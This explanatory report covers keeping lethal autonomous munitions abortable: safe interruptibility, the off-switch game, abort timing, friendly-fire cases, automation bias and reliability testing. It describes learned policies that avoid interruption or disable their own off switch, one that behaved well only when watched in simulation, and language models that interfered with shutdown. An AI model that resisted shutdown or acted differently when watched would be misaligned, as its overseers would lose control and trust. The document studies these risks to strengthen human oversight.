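A policy may also fly out of contact for reasons unrelated to avoiding an abort. If training rewards survival against air defences, the policy will tend to fly low behind hills, which hides the munition from the crew's transmitter as well as from enemy radar. The limit on time out of contact is therefore needed even when aborts don't affect the training score.

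### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this problem with a warehouse robot. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut down the robot outside and carry it in, so the robot earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted the outdoor work more.

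"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy and keeps it out of the robot's model of how the world works. The paper calls a policy *safely interruptible* if, in the long run, it acts as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. The robot then has no reason to avoid or seek interruption.

Whether a policy learns to avoid aborts depends on the training method. Q-learning, a standard method, values a step by its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the action actually taken next, even if an operator forced it. In the detour example, Q-learning gives the direct route its full value of 1, because the best next action is to complete the strike, so it chooses that route over the detour at 0.9. Sarsa includes the forced aborts, so it values the direct route at 0.7 and chooses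 the detour. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this by changing Sarsa slightly so that it uses the action the policy would have chosen instead of the forced one.

Langlois and Everitt tested several training methods in a small grid world where the policy could disable its own off switch. Policies trained with Q-learning or a corrected version of Sarsa left the switch alone. Policies trained with ordinary Sarsa disabled it, as did those trained with an evolution strategy, which tries many variants of a policy and keeps those with the highest total score. In another test world, a supervisor simulated the policy's behaviour before letting it act. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy produced a policy that behaved well in the simulation but exploited a flaw in the scoring when it acted for real.

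The methods that ignored the off switch also ignored damage. In a third test world, a bottle of whisky on the route made the agent's later moves partly random, and the policies that left the off switch alone did not avoid the bottle. A weapon's policy trained in this way might likewise take no account of a damaged rudder that distorts its commands.

#### Where the guarantee stops

The mathematical results come with conditions that matter for a weapon:

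- The training record must mark an abort as a replaced action. If the log shows only "attacked, scored 0", Q-learning makes the same mistake as Sarsa.
- While the policy is still learning, interruptions in any given situation must not be certain, or it never finds out what lies beyond them. An operator can't let an occasional live dive at a bus continue for the sake of the training data, so this kind of learning belongs in a simulator.
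- The guarantee describes behaviour after unlimited practice in a world with a finite number of states. A network that has trained for a month on camera pictures has neither.
- Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly towards higher total scores, can easily gain the same property. Such methods are common in robotics.
- They also leave interruptions at a known time unsolved. A munition's time limit is one, and a policy could learn to rush its attack just before the limit expires.

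Most of these difficulties arise when a policy keeps learning while people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong note that a policy is already safely interruptible if its training is complete before anyone adds the interruption. For a munition, it is simplest to train the policy without aborts, freeze it, and add the abort from outside.

### The off-switch game

A different approach is to design the machine so that allowing an abort serves its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to stop it. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. If the value of the action is *U*, acting at once is worth the average of *U*. Waiting is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), because a rational person stops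 every harmful action and allows every good one. Waiting is therefore never worse, and it is better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or harmful.

Suppose, with invented figures for the hilltop example, that a strike is worth +1 if the radar stands alone and −5 if a bus is beside it, and that the munition's software estimates a 10 per cent chance of a bus. Attacking at once has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Waiting for a perfect operator has an expected value of 0.9, because the operator stops every attack that would hit a bus and no others.

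If the operator decides wrongly in a share *e* of cases, whether or not a bus is there, waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 − *e*) − 0.5 × *e*. This drops below 0.4 once the operator errs more than about 36 per cent of the time, and software built on this model would then ignore the operator. If the software puts the chance of a bus at zero, attacking is worth 1 and waiting is worth 1 − *e*, so any chance of operator error is enough reason to ignore the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this result in some settings, arguing that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

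This result is a warning for weapons because the model defers to its operator only when it is unsure, and neural networks can be confidently wrong on unfamiliar images, which is when the operator is most needed. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when the human is imperfect, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Too much uncertainty is also a problem, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a robot that asks so often that it is hardly useful. The off-switch game doesn't describe a policy that simply maximises a fixed score, as in the detour example.

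Some language models have interfered with shutdown in experiments. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cautions that this shows such behaviour is possible, not that it is common. How much to worry about more capable systems is disputed. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for catastrophic danger from machines that resist shutdown needs much more evidence, and that the technical remedies reduce performance considerably. A weapon's designer doesn't have to settle that dispute, because a motor cut-off with its own wire works whether or not the policy would have resisted, and it doesn't reduce the policy's performance.

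### Four rules for the specification

These findings lead to four rules that a programme office can write into a contract and an inspector can check.

1. **No learned component in the termination path.** The inspector traces every part between the receiver and the cut-off or arming device, including its power supply and any signal that arms it. A learned model may be allowed to request termination as an extra trigger, but nothing it does may delay or prevent one. *GURU* reports a similar preference at the US nuclear regulator, which expects physics-based models in safety-significant roles.
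2. **A conventional backup for recall.** The backup autopilot has its own computer and its own sensors for attitude and position. It takes over as soon as the abort order arrives and keeps control until an authenticated order to resume. Testers can check this by sending a recall during the misbehaving-policy test from the example requirements.
3. **No abort outcomes in the training reward.** The inspector reads the scoring code and the training logs, both for the simulator and for any recorded missions. Deleting aborted flights from the records isn't a clean solution, since Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted runs can introduce a bias as well. If operators mostly abort flights in which the munition has lost its target, deleting those flights makes the manoeuvres that lose targets look better than they are. Engineers can still use pictures from aborted flights to improve recognition,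 as long as the outcome doesn't affect the policy's score.
4. **No change of mission limits by the model.** The permitted area, the time limit and the approved target sit in memory that the policy can read but not write. A planning model may suggest a larger area, but only a person with the authority to approve the attack can enter it.

The fourth rule is easy to break by accident if a learned model also estimates the munition's position, because an error in the estimate has the same effect as moving the boundary. The monitor should therefore compare the estimate with an independent source, such as the inertial unit, and abort when the two differ by more than the margin allows.

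## Check that people can abort in time, for one weapon or many

Keeping the learned policy out of the abort path doesn't help if the abort order arrives too late. The US Department of Defense directive requires that operators of a supervised weapon be able to end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". Engineers have to convert that outcome into a deadline in seconds, then find out whether people can act that quickly.

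### The time budget

Test ranges add up every delay from the tracking data to the vehicle's response, including the safety officer's reaction time. The Range Commanders Council warns that a longer total delay may lead a range to cancel launches in milder winds or destroy a straying vehicle that might still have completed a useful mission.

The same calculation applies to the school bus on the hilltop. The times below are illustrative, and the time to notice includes the delay before the camera image reaches the screen.

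| Step | Time | Distance at 70 m/s | Distance at 250 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the bus | 3 s | 210 m | 750 m |
| Understand and decide | 5 s | 350 m | 1,250 m |
| Send the order | 0.5 s | 35 m | 125 m |
| Weapon begins to act | 0.25 s | 18 m | 63 m |
| Total | 8.75 s | about 610 m | about 2,190 m |

The weapon must then miss the bus. If it needs three seconds to pull away, as in the earlier phase-by-phase example, the operator can save the bus this way only if it appears at least 11.75 seconds before impact, when a weapon travelling at 70 metres per second is about 820 metres away. Disarming takes half a second in that example, so it would work if the bus appears at least 9.25 seconds before impact.

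People account for eight of the 8.75 seconds. Halving the transmission delay saves about 18 metres at the lower speed, whereas noticing the bus one second sooner saves 70. A programme with a limited budget should therefore improve the display and the training before buying a faster radio.

The times in the budget should be based on operators' slow responses. If three and five seconds are typical values, roughly half of all aborts will take longer than the total. To meet the example requirement of 99 successful aborts in 100, testers need a time that nearly every trained operator can achieve, including at night and late in a dull shift. Testers should also make the bus appear unexpectedly, because an operator who expects one will react faster.

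The commander must also decide what damage counts as "unacceptable". A single munition does all its damage at once, so operators must abort it before impact. A group that attacks one target after another may hit the wrong target before anyone can react, and operators may only be able to prevent the second mistake. A requirement for a group should specify whether that is acceptable.

### Ways to gain time

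**Alerts.** Software that highlights a vehicle near the target might cut the time an operator takes to notice it from three seconds to one. A weapon moving at 70 metres per second would travel 140 metres less in that time. But the software will also raise false alarms. Suppose civilians appear in one attack out of 100, and the software detects them 95 per cent of the time but also raises an alarm in 5 per cent of the other attacks. About five alarms in six will then be false, and operators may learn to dismiss alarms. They may also stop looking for anything the software hasn't highlighted.

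At a **hold point**, the munition can circle short of the target until the operator has checked the area and released it. The operator then does most of the noticing and deciding before the attack run. But 30 seconds of circling at 70 metres per second uses up 2.1 kilometres of range, exposes the munition to air defences and gives the target time to leave. From a hold point two kilometres out, the run still lasts about 29 seconds, and the operator can't wave the munition off in time if a bus appears in the last 12 seconds.

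For a second look, the munition can fly past once with its warhead safe, or a second drone can watch from another angle. An object that looks like a launcher from the front may be recognisable as a lorry from the side. A fly-past gives up surprise and exposes the munition twice, while a second drone costs money and needs someone to watch its video.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq, its crews had more time than the example budget allows but still shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

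On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew fired on a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot display showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic friend-or-foe query and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

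The British inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. The crew lacked the wider air picture that might have identified the jet, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

US Central Command's investigation (2004) attributed the misidentification to the transponder, according to the Defense Department news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*. The British inquiry counted the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, which also included the computer's very broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles. The British explanation is more useful to a designer because some transponders will always fail, but an army can change its criteria and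 training.

The other aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. According to a Washington Post report reprinted by the AI Incident Database, the military took more than 20 months to release its findings and disciplined nobody.

#### A small error rate among 41,000 flights

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, and two of them, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory report. The computer could have misread a far smaller share of the aircraft it tracked. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine engagements of enemy missiles. If the system mistook one flight in 20,000 for a missile, it would produce about two false threats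 in addition to the nine real ones.

An operator who sees a threat on the screen therefore has good reason to doubt that the threat is real, even when the software is almost always right. The same applies when a learned policy searches a town for a few launchers among thousands of lorries.

The Defense Science Board called for more operator oversight and control of Patriot's major actions. It also judged the missile defence a substantial success, and said that Patriot would need a largely automatic mode against heavy missile attacks. The operators' role should therefore depend on the threat. A battery that faces a few missiles among thousands of friendly flights can wait longer before firing than one under heavy attack.

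Hawley traces the crews' excessive trust to decisions others had made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training didn't reflect this. The Army trained crews in fixed drills and put inexperienced people in key posts. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also let some of the officers' skills in following the wider air picture "atrophy".

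### Five minutes without an order to stop

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy jets over the Red Sea. The first destroyed an F/A-18, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and the second narrowly missed another jet. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the officer leading the watch gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. The ship launched both missiles within about a minute, so an order that late could not have helped either crew.

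The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that sailors ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire, and didn't know that the ship's friend-or-foe system had failed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), gives as causes too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a shipmate is making a mistake.

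The ship's weapons did not use learned policies, but the same kind of delay could make any commanded abort come too late. An abort drill should therefore start with an ambiguous report from outside the crew, not when the operator reaches for the button, and should time the whole exchange.

### Experiments on trusting automation

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested it with a simulated drone strike. In the first experiment, 135 participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. They then had to recall which symbol went with one of the images. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire.

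When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed, little better than chance. Participants who were less sure of their first answer were more likely to reverse it. An operator who glimpses a bus for half a second is in a similar position if the software labels the scene clear.

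The task was deliberately artificial, and other evidence suggests that experts do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited their work.

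*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each participant identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. Their training may explain this, but the comparison can't prove it, since people who choose a military academy may already differ from others. The survey also took a typical cadet 12 minutes, so it can't reproduce the conditions an operator faces in the fourth hour of a watch.

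Improving the software may make supervision harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An operator who has watched 500 correct attacks has little reason to expect the next one to go wrong. Trainers can counter this by including faulty attacks in simulator sessions often enough that operators keep looking for them.

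People can also distrust a system that is right. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. A display that only makes operators doubt the machine would therefore lead them to reject correct outputs as well as wrong ones.

### What the operator must see

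The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for example one that shows which actions they must take and which the system will take. For an abort, the display needs at least the following:

- **A current picture of the aim point and its surroundings, with its age.** A clear road in a picture that is ten seconds old may now have a bus on it.
- **The approved target beside the present aim point.** The operator can then see whether the tracker has moved to a different vehicle.
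- **The evidence behind a label.** Patriot's symbol told its crew that a missile was coming. A display that added "no transponder reply" and "flight path also fits a landing aircraft" would have given them a reason to wait.
- **Any failed sensor or link.** The Gettysburg's watch didn't know that its friend-or-foe system was down, and the Tornado's cockpit may have given no warning of its transponder fault.
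- **The time left for each kind of abort.** When a wave-off is no longer possible, the display should offer disarming instead.
- **What the weapon will do if nobody acts.** "Attacks in 14 seconds" is more useful than "tracking".

The abort control should also be designed to prevent accidental aborts. In a missile-defence test on 22 June 2017, a sailor mistakenly marked the incoming target as friendly, which made the interceptor destroy itself, according to the CSIS Missile Defense Project's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test*. In combat, the same error could have let a missile through. A separate abort button would prevent this kind of false abort, because changing a label would no longer stop a weapon. But the crew would have to remember to press the button after correcting a label. A prompt to choose whether to abort could help, but it would add a second or two.

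### One operator with several weapons

Supervising more weapons mainly increases the time it takes to notice a problem. If an operator supervises 20 munitions and looks at each camera feed in turn for two seconds, a bus may be in view for 40 seconds before the operator sees it.

The budget gives a rough limit on how many pictures one operator can watch. If a bus appears 30 seconds before impact, pulling away takes three seconds, and deciding, sending and starting to act take another 5.75. That leaves about 21 seconds for noticing the bus, enough to check ten pictures in turn. If two buses appear at once, the second must wait at least five seconds while the operator deals with the first. In that time, a weapon moving at 70 metres per second travels at least another 350 metres.

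The limit applies only to munitions in their attack runs. A crew could supervise 100 munitions if 90 of them were holding at any time, but the attack would take longer, giving defenders more time to respond. Another option is to let software choose which pictures the operator sees. The operator can then handle more weapons but will probably miss whatever the software misses.

Research tools exist for this kind of work. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a simulation in which 32 members of the public each guided many aircraft past a danger zone to a landing strip, while an AI teammate suggested routes that they could accept, reject or ignore. The teammate's apparent rank and humanity affected how much people trusted it, although neither makes its advice more accurate. The second experiment by Holbrook and colleagues likewise found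 that people trusted the most human-like robot modestly more than the least human-like one. An abort display should therefore present its advice without a face or a rank. Neither study measures how many armed weapons one person can safely supervise.

Faster targeting adds to the load on the people who monitor weapons. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets, needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. A small staff that can approve strikes this quickly could have far more weapons in flight than people to watch them.

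### The arithmetic of a group

If each vehicle aborts on command with probability 0.999 and failures are independent, the chance that all *n* vehicles abort is 0.999ⁿ. Even for a single vehicle, 0.999 is hard to demonstrate.

| Vehicles | Chance that all stop | Expected runaways |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1 |

For all 1,000 vehicles to stop 99 times in 100, each may fail only about once in 100,000 attempts. Planning for a vehicle that fails to stop is usually more practical. If each vehicle also has a timer that fails once in 100 times, independently of the abort, the expected number still dangerous after the time limit drops from one to 0.01.

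It is optimistic to assume that failures are independent when every vehicle runs the same software, because a coding error that makes one receiver ignore an order at a particular moment can make all of them ignore it. In the extreme case, the whole one-in-1,000 failure rate comes from such an error. All 1,000 vehicles then stop in 999 of every 1,000 attempts, and none stops in the other. The average is still one runaway per attempt, and the chance that every vehicle stops is higher than with independent failures, but the worst case is far worse. If failures were independent, the chance of ten or more runaways in an attempt would be about one in nine million.

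Testing vehicles one at a time may not reveal a shared fault, particularly one that appears only when hundreds of radios transmit together. The directive requires analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", and for a group that analysis should include aborts sent to all the vehicles at once. A programme can also limit the damage from a shared fault by fitting half the vehicles with one design of abort receiver and half with another.

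### Broadcast, relay or subgroup

| Method | Advantage | Weakness | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast to all | Reaches every vehicle in radio range at once | A hill or jammer can cut off part of the group, and a stolen key can stop the whole attack | A ceasefire or a software fault |
| Relay from vehicle to vehicle | Reaches vehicles beyond the crew's own signal | Each step adds delay and another chance of failure | A widely spread group |
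| Order to a subgroup | Lets the rest of the attack continue | Needs a correct, current list of members | A bus beside one target |

If each munition has its own key, operators must send each one a separate abort order. If each order takes 20 milliseconds, as an encrypted range command does, sending 1,000 orders over one channel takes 20 seconds. A shared key needs only one message, but anyone who captures one munition could obtain the key. With a digital signature, one message works for every munition, and a captured munition doesn't contain the key needed to sign orders.

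Suppose vehicles relay an abort order, and each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and takes a tenth of a second. A vehicle ten steps away receives the order about 90 per cent of the time, one second after it is sent. With three independent ten-step routes, the order arrives about 99.9 per cent of the time. The abort receivers should relay the order themselves, because a fault in the group's planning software could block the abort for every vehicle further along if that software relayed it.

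The crew can define a subgroup by serial number, area or target. Serial numbers are unambiguous but slow to look up. An order to "everything within 500 metres of the school" is quick, but each vehicle must be able to determine its own position. If the crew waves off one munition, the group's software may treat the target as unattacked and send another. An order by target prevents this. An abort prompted by the bus should therefore also bar the whole group from attacking the radar until someone with authority to approve the attack lifts the ban.

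The crew also needs to know which vehicles have stopped. Replies from 1,000 vehicles would take another 20 seconds at the same message length, so each subgroup could combine its replies and report only the vehicles that did not respond. A missing reply may mean that the vehicle did not stop or that the message was lost, so the display should show the vehicle's last known position and heading. Vehicles that have stopped need separate holding heights or areas, or the abort could cause collisions.

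### What is public about US plans

The Pentagon is organising to use more unmanned weapons. Peniston (2026) reports in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* that the planned command would be the military's twelfth combatant command. The November memo obtained by Vincent describes the command's mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and sets 4 December 2026 as the date for directing the services to create career fields for robotics. These fields could help the military avoid putting inexperienced people in key posts, as it did with Patriot, if training covers supervising and aborting attacks.

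None of the milestones that Vincent lists sets a maximum number of weapons per operator or a standard for stopping a group, though classified programmes may have both. The Navy's 2025 boat trials offer some public evidence of how US groups behave when control fails. During the trials, a single satellite outage left two dozen vessels drifting. They stopped, but they all depended on the same network, so nobody could direct them to a safer place until it recovered.

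## Show by test and analysis that the abort works

The Range Commanders Council requires termination systems used on US test ranges to have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at the lower 95 per cent confidence bound. Reliability is the probability that the system works when needed, so 0.999 allows one missed abort in 1,000.

The confidence bound reflects the strength of the evidence. A system that passes ten tests out of ten may be perfect, but one that fails a fifth of the time would also pass all ten about once in nine attempts. The lower 95 per cent bound is the lowest reliability that the results don't rule out. A reliability is ruled out if a system with that reliability would do at least this well less than 5 per cent of the time. The best estimate of the reliability must therefore exceed 0.999 for the bound to reach 0.999.

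### How many trials would prove it

Suppose an abort works with probability *R* and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* successes in a row is *R*ⁿ. To show a reliability of *R* with 95 per cent confidence, testers need enough successes to bring that chance down to 0.05:

*R*ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*R*)

| Reliability to show | Trials if none fails | Trials if one fails |
|---|---|---|
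| 0.9 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of flawless trials is three divided by the failure rate that the testers want to rule out.

A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the rate the requirement allows, still has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials, and so of failing the test.

Demonstrating the example requirement drawn from Directive 3000.09, that at least 99 in 100 commanded aborts succeed, takes 299 trials without a failure. This is feasible for a wave-off, because the munition survives and can break off several attacks in one flight. But 300 wave-offs by ten aircraft test only ten receivers. If one receiver in 50 has a bad solder joint, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of the ten will have the defect. Such a test is therefore much stronger evidence about the software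 than about the quality of manufacture.

### How ranges meet the figure

Under the boxed text of the Range Commanders Council's standard, a project meets the requirement for a termination system by following the design rules, testing the components thoroughly and checking the entire system before flight, rather than by firing 2,995 vehicles. The plain text also requires a reliability analysis.

The FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), a draft guide for commercial launches with less hazardous failures, sets out a milder version of the same programme. It has three stages:

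- In *qualification* testing, engineers expose a few units to conditions worse than they expect in flight. These units never fly. Temperatures go 10 °C beyond the ordinary test range, and vibration is 4.5 decibels stronger, which makes the shaking about 1.7 times as large.
- In *acceptance* testing, every unit that will fly goes through the expected conditions, or through a set minimum if that is harsher. This finds bad solder joints and other faults of workmanship. For most parts, the minimum temperature range is −24 to +61 °C.
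- The *end-to-end* test checks the complete system in its final flight configuration, no more than 14 days before the planned launch. Engineers must repeat it if anyone changes the configuration or unplugs a connector, or if lightning strikes.

If a unit fails, the team must reach an FAA representative before touching the test set-up, unless people are in danger. It must then find the root cause and show that similar parts don't have the same defect.

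#### Why three units can be enough

The draft typically asks for only one to three qualification units. Three successes under ordinary conditions would show, with 95% confidence, only that reliability is at least 0.37 (the cube root of 0.05). Three successes under overstress would be much more informative, as an invented example shows.

Suppose three receivers keep working when engineers shake them 1.68 times as hard as in flight. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 37 per cent of all such receivers would survive that level. Suppose also that the level at which receivers fail follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation known from earlier tests to be 0.17 times the flight level. The average receiver must then withstand at least 1.62 times the flight level. That is about 3.7 standard deviations above the flight level, so at most about one receiver in 8,000 would fail from vibration in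 flight.

The result depends on estimates of how much the units vary and how hard the flight will shake them. If either estimate is wrong, testing three units proves very little. US rules therefore require launch operators to measure the conditions the equipment meets in flight and compare them with the prediction.

### Analysing what nobody can test

Tests of single components don't show how their failures combine. The FAA's *Guide to Reusable Launch and Reentry Vehicle Reliability Analysis* (2005) lists seven methods for analyzing these combinations. It was written for earlier licensing rules, but the methods are general. The examples here apply them to a loitering munition.

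| Method | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability block diagram | Engineers draw which parts must all work and which can replace each other | Two receivers side by side, followed by one motor cut-off |
| Parts count | They add up the failure rates of all the parts | 200 parts that each fail once in ten million flights give one failure in 50,000 |
| Failure modes, effects and criticality analysis | They list every way each part can fail, with its effect, severity and likelihood | A cut-off relay sticks closed, so the motor keeps running |
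| Fault tree | They start from an unwanted event and work back to its causes | "Munition flies on after a valid abort" |
| Event tree | They start from one fault and follow what could happen next | The link fails during the dive, and the timer does or doesn't act |
| Reliability allocation | They divide the permitted failure rate among the parts | Four parts share one failure in 1,000, so each may fail once in 4,000 |
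| Monte Carlo simulation | A computer repeats the calculation with randomly varied inputs | Battery and receiver failure rates vary within their uncertainty |

The main mistake to avoid is again overlooking a shared fault, which analysts call a *common-cause failure*. Two receivers that each work 97 per cent of the time appear to have a combined reliability of 0.9991, which meets the range figure. If both use a connector that fails once in 500 flights, their combined reliability drops to 0.997.

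An older FAA rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight safety system analysis* (2011), is still a useful checklist for finding such causes. It required analysts to account for human and procedural errors, faults in the test equipment, and any other system on the vehicle that could switch the termination system to safe. They also had to identify functions that nobody tests or can test. The rule no longer governs launches because all licensing now falls under a single newer rule, Part 450, as the FAA (2026) announced in March. But a contract can still require the same analysis.

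### How the FAA scales the requirement to the danger

Part 450 requires 0.999 only for some launches, depending on the *conditional expected casualties*, the average number of people whom a particular failure would kill or seriously injure. The thresholds come from *Subpart C—Safety Requirements* in the eCFR, the continuously updated online version of the federal regulations, and apply to areas that the operator doesn't control.

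| Expected casualties if the failure happens | What the operator needs | Reliability at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.01 | A highly reliable flight safety system | 0.999 for the part on board, and 0.999 for the part on the ground |
| Between 0.001 and 0.01 | A system that meets less demanding design and test rules | 0.9 in the FAA's draft guide, no figure in the rule |
| No more than 0.001 | No abort system for this purpose | None |

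Because the onboard and ground parts each have their own figure, a system that only just meets both works 998 times in 1,000.

The tiers are arithmetically consistent. If a failure would cause 0.01 casualties on average and the abort fails one time in ten, the average falls to 0.001, the level at which the FAA requires no abort. If a failure would cause one casualty on average, an abort that fails one time in 1,000 reduces the average to the same level. This calculation excludes any harm from the abort itself, such as from falling debris.

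A weapon's programme office could scale its own reliability requirement this way. An abort reliability of 0.9 may be enough over empty sea. A strike that would kill or injure ten people on a school bus has a consequence 1,000 times the FAA's upper threshold, and even an abort that works 999 times in 1,000 leaves 0.01 expected casualties.

#### Proposed changes

In November 2026 the FAA proposed three changes to these rules, with public comments due by 9 December. Two of the changes matter to anyone who wants to adapt the rules for a weapon.

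The first would let operators switch off the abort only during phases of flight in which it would not materially reduce the risk, then switch it on again for a later phase, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). This could prevent false aborts, but the system might not come back on when a genuine abort is needed. A weapon with such a switch would need tests of every change from off to on.

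The second would have operators average the casualties from aborted flights and stray flights into a single figure for each failure mode in each significant period of flight. Some operators had calculated a separate figure for each outcome. Averaging can hide a rare but serious outcome. Suppose a steering fault leads to a successful abort 95 per cent of the time, with 0.002 expected casualties, and to a stray flight the other 5 per cent, with 0.1 expected casualties. The average is about 0.007, below the limit of 0.01, although the figure for the stray flight is ten times the limit. A weapon's specification should require separate figures for aborted and stray flights.

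The rules may change further, because the US Department of Transportation has announced plans for a major regulatory overhaul in 2027 (*Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space*).

### Why the argument fails for a learned component

The formula for the number of trials works for a neural network as well as for a valve. If testers freeze the network, draw 2,995 situations at random from those in which it will be used, and see no failures, they have shown a reliability of 0.999. But the shortcut that lets ranges avoid those trials doesn't work for a neural network.

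**A network fails on particular inputs rather than by wearing out.** Valves and batteries fail through corrosion, fatigue and bad workmanship, so engineers can estimate their failure rates from earlier parts. A network's weights stay the same, and it normally gives the same answer to the same picture every time. Every copy therefore fails on the same inputs. A handbook failure rate for the chip it runs on doesn't cover these errors.

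**Learned models have no overstress test with a known margin.** A receiver that works at 71 °C will almost certainly work at 61 °C. But a network that recognises a bus in thick fog may miss it in light snow or when a tree's shadow crosses the roof. Testers can make pictures harder for people to recognise, but they have no scale of difficulty on which a network that recognises the harder picture is guaranteed to recognise the easier one.

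**An enemy chooses some of the inputs.** Unlike heat and vibration acting on a receiver, an enemy can search for a network's weak points. A network that fails on one picture in 1,000 looks excellent in random tests. But if an enemy finds a paint pattern that causes the failure and puts it on every vehicle, the failure rate against those vehicles will be close to 100 per cent.

**Trials of one version of the network don't count as evidence for the next.** If engineers retrain it every four weeks, they would have to run about 107 real trials a day to complete all 2,995 before the next version arrives.

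A computer can run 2,995 simulated trials overnight, but the result applies only to situations that the simulator reproduces. Suppose the network fails once in 1,000 times in simulated situations, but one real situation in 100 is unlike anything in the simulator, and the network fails in half of those. Its real failure rate is then about six in 1,000. Running ten million more simulated trials would give a more precise estimate of the failure rate in simulated situations, but it would not detect the failures in situations the simulator leaves out.

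Even conventional software doesn't fit the range argument well. The FAA's draft guide leaves software out of its tests, and eCFR sets no reliability figure for it. Developers must instead write "complete and correct" safety requirements, trace each one to a test, and have an independent team test the safety-critical parts. This method works for a receiver program whose requirement is "after a valid abort order, open the cut-off", but not for a network that has to recognise a bus.

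The programme can still prove the termination path by ordinary methods if the path contains no learned component.

### What Section 3 of the directive adds

The US military's main rules on retesting are in Section 3 of Directive 3000.09. The section applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however they are bought. The Department of Defense requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, and repeated cyber tests. Weapons that use AI also need tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram them with new data.

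The most relevant rule requires suitable testing of any change made after *initial operational testing*, the first full trial of a weapon by its users, to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Testers must use the best methods the department has, including automated tools such as simulation where feasible.

Testers must also check whether an update adds new *operating states*. For a loitering munition, these states could be searching, attacking, holding and disarmed. If there is a new state, testers examine how the weapon behaves in it, as directed by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. A *state transition matrix* lists the possible changes between states. A change to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

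Comparing the old and new matrices can reveal a dangerous update. Suppose engineers add a feature that resumes an attack when the target radar comes back on. The new matrix would show that the munition can go from holding to attacking without an authenticated order, so it could return to the hilltop by itself after aborting because of the school bus.

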